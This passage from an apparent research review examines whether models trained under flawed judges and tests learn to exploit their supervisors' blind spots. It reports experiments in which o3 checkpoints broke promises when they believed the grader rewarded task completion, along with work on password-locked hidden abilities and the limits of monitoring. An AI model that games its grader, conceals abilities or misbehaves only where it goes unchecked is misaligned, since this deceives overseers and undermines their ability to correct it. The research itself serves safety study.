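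When these false rejections fell on eight recognizable types of question, 87% of their effect on training questions carried over to new ones, but only 3% remained on new questions resembling the rejected ones when the rejections fell on a random half of the questions of every type. False rejections are wrong labels rather than missing ones, but the result suggests how to test missing labels. If an experimenter withholds labels from individual questions at random, correction from similar questions may make up for the missing labels, and the student will then behave well on either account. Withholding every label in randomly chosen groups of questions would be a better test.

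The same research swapped judges with different blind spots. Students answered more often on new questions where only their own judge would have rewarded the wrong answer, and this held for 18 of 20 pairs of judges. The students' behavior therefore depended on their judge's particular blind spot. That alone doesn't favor the strategic account, because different judges also give different rewards.

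Another result makes a simpler explanation plausible. The researchers trained a linear probe on the untrained student's internal states to predict a judge's verdicts. The probe also predicted which new questions the student would refuse after training, with an AUROC of 0.93 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The student already represented the kinds of question that the judge treated differently, so training could teach it to refuse some of them without teaching it anything about the judge.

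Switching between Zhang's two sets of tests also amounts to switching supervisors. After training, the models that had to pass the larger set did only 0.2 percentage points better on new tasks than those that had to pass the smaller one, and a difference of 1.5 points or more was unlikely. Correcting many of the errors in the blind spot had little measurable effect on other tasks, at least in these small models.

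### Matching difficulty and confidence

A student can make more errors in a blind spot even before fine-tuning, because the inputs there may be harder. Suppose it makes errors on 25% of hard inputs and 5% of easy ones. If three-quarters of the inputs in the blind spot are hard, but only a quarter of the checked inputs are, its error rate is 20% in the blind spot and 10% on the checked inputs. The rate is twice as high in the blind spot even though the student responds only to difficulty.

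It is useful to compare blind-spot inputs with unlabeled inputs that the supervisor could judge, that are equally hard, and on which the student was equally confident before training. Matching them with checked inputs isn't enough, because only the checked inputs received correction.

Zhang controlled for difficulty and found almost the same relationship between weak tests and rewarded errors, with a correlation of 0.79, so difficulty alone doesn't explain where the wrong programs earned rewards. But Zhang didn't match the models' confidence, and no recent study seems to have matched both difficulty and confidence in this way. Confidence matters especially for the deception score, because hesitant answers are the easiest to lose.

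### Changing what the student believes

The last control is the most informative because it leaves the labels unchanged. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) came closest to running it in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training, and fine-tuned two copies of each on invented documents, such as articles and memos. The documents for one copy described a grader that rewards completing tasks and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty, while those for the other copy reversed the two preferences.

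The researchers then tested whether the models would break an explicit promise in order to complete a coding task. The table shows how often they did.

| Checkpoint | Grader said to reward task completion | Grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint's behavior depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. Missing correction can't explain the difference between the two copies, since they started from the same model and neither received labels for the promise task. The difference was much smaller at the early checkpoint, which suggests that reinforcement learning strengthened this dependence.

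Højmark and colleagues had good reason to describe the grader in documents rather than in the prompt, since a capable model may recognize a statement in the prompt as a test. In one example, a model chose what users wanted because it reasoned that graders would reward it. They also gave the grader and another authority opposite preferences in every set of documents. Otherwise, a model might infer that users or developers want whatever the grader rewards, and follow the grader for their sake.

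These results show that a model can represent its grader and act on this, as the strategic account requires. They don't show selective misbehavior, because the documents changed what the grader was said to reward, not what it could check. A direct test would give one copy of the model documents saying that the grader runs every program, and give another copy documents saying that it reads only a summary. If the second copy cheated more in ways that only running the code would reveal, that would be strong evidence for the strategic account. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tried this.

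### When nobody can grade the task

Most of these controls require true answers for inputs in the blind spot, and a real supervisor doesn't have them. Bowkis and colleagues point out that generalization can't be measured directly if nobody can evaluate performance on the true task. A developer can train on easier tasks and hope that good behavior generalizes to the true task, but success on the easier tasks doesn't establish that it has.

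More detailed training records don't solve the problem. Moya and colleagues prove that the complete record of prompts, answers and rewards has the same probability distribution whether all the accepted answers are correct or some are wrong, so no monitor that uses only this record can tell the two cases apart. They also prove that no adjustment based on the record alone can be guaranteed to reduce accepted errors without also reducing correct answers. Audits that reveal whether some of the accepted answers are correct can make such a guarantee possible.

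When true answers are lacking, researchers can create an artificial blind spot. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that an expert can grade but a nonexpert can't, or research problems whose solutions appeared after the model's training data ends. Researchers can then use the expert's answers to check how the model behaved where the nonexpert couldn't judge. It remains uncertain whether a model would behave the same way in a blind spot that experts share.

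Changing the student's beliefs partly avoids this problem. If two copies of a model behave differently after reading different claims about the supervisor, an experimenter can observe the difference without knowing which behavior is better. Højmark and colleagues did this with programming style, for example by measuring whether models used single or double quotation marks. Such a test can show that beliefs about a supervisor affect behavior, but experimenters still need true answers to find out whether the effect is harmful.

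### From narrow experiments to full-scale training

Much of the evidence comes from fine-tuning on a small, uniform set of examples, whereas developers train on a broad mixture of tasks. *Narrow finetuning is different* gives several reasons the results may not carry over to broader training. A broad mixture may correct errors that a narrow dataset leaves uncorrected. Narrow training can also make a subject unnaturally prominent. When researchers inspected a model fine-tuned on false facts, they found traces of those facts in its internal activations even before anyone asked a relevant question. Mixing ordinary text into the training data made the facts less prominent, though the model still treated them as true.

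This concern also applies to the experiment on o3. Højmark and colleagues deliberately left ordinary text out of the training mixture because models often failed to use the new beliefs in later tasks. The beliefs taught by the documents may therefore have affected behavior more strongly than beliefs acquired during normal training would. However, the early and late checkpoints went through the same procedure, so the beliefs' prominence alone doesn't easily explain why the effect was much larger in the late one. Both checkpoints also came from a large reinforcement-learning run at a major developer, which makes them more realistic than models trained only for an experiment.

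Narrow training can also make a behavior easier to remove. One commenter on *Narrow finetuning is different*, who had studied models that hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password, guessed that recovering the ability would take 2 to 10 times as many examples as the experiments indicated. Another commenter replied to the general concern that almost all training after pretraining is narrow, including at the largest developers. Narrow and broad training differ in degree, and researchers can test how much the difference matters by adding the same examples to a broad training mixture and checking whether the effect remains.
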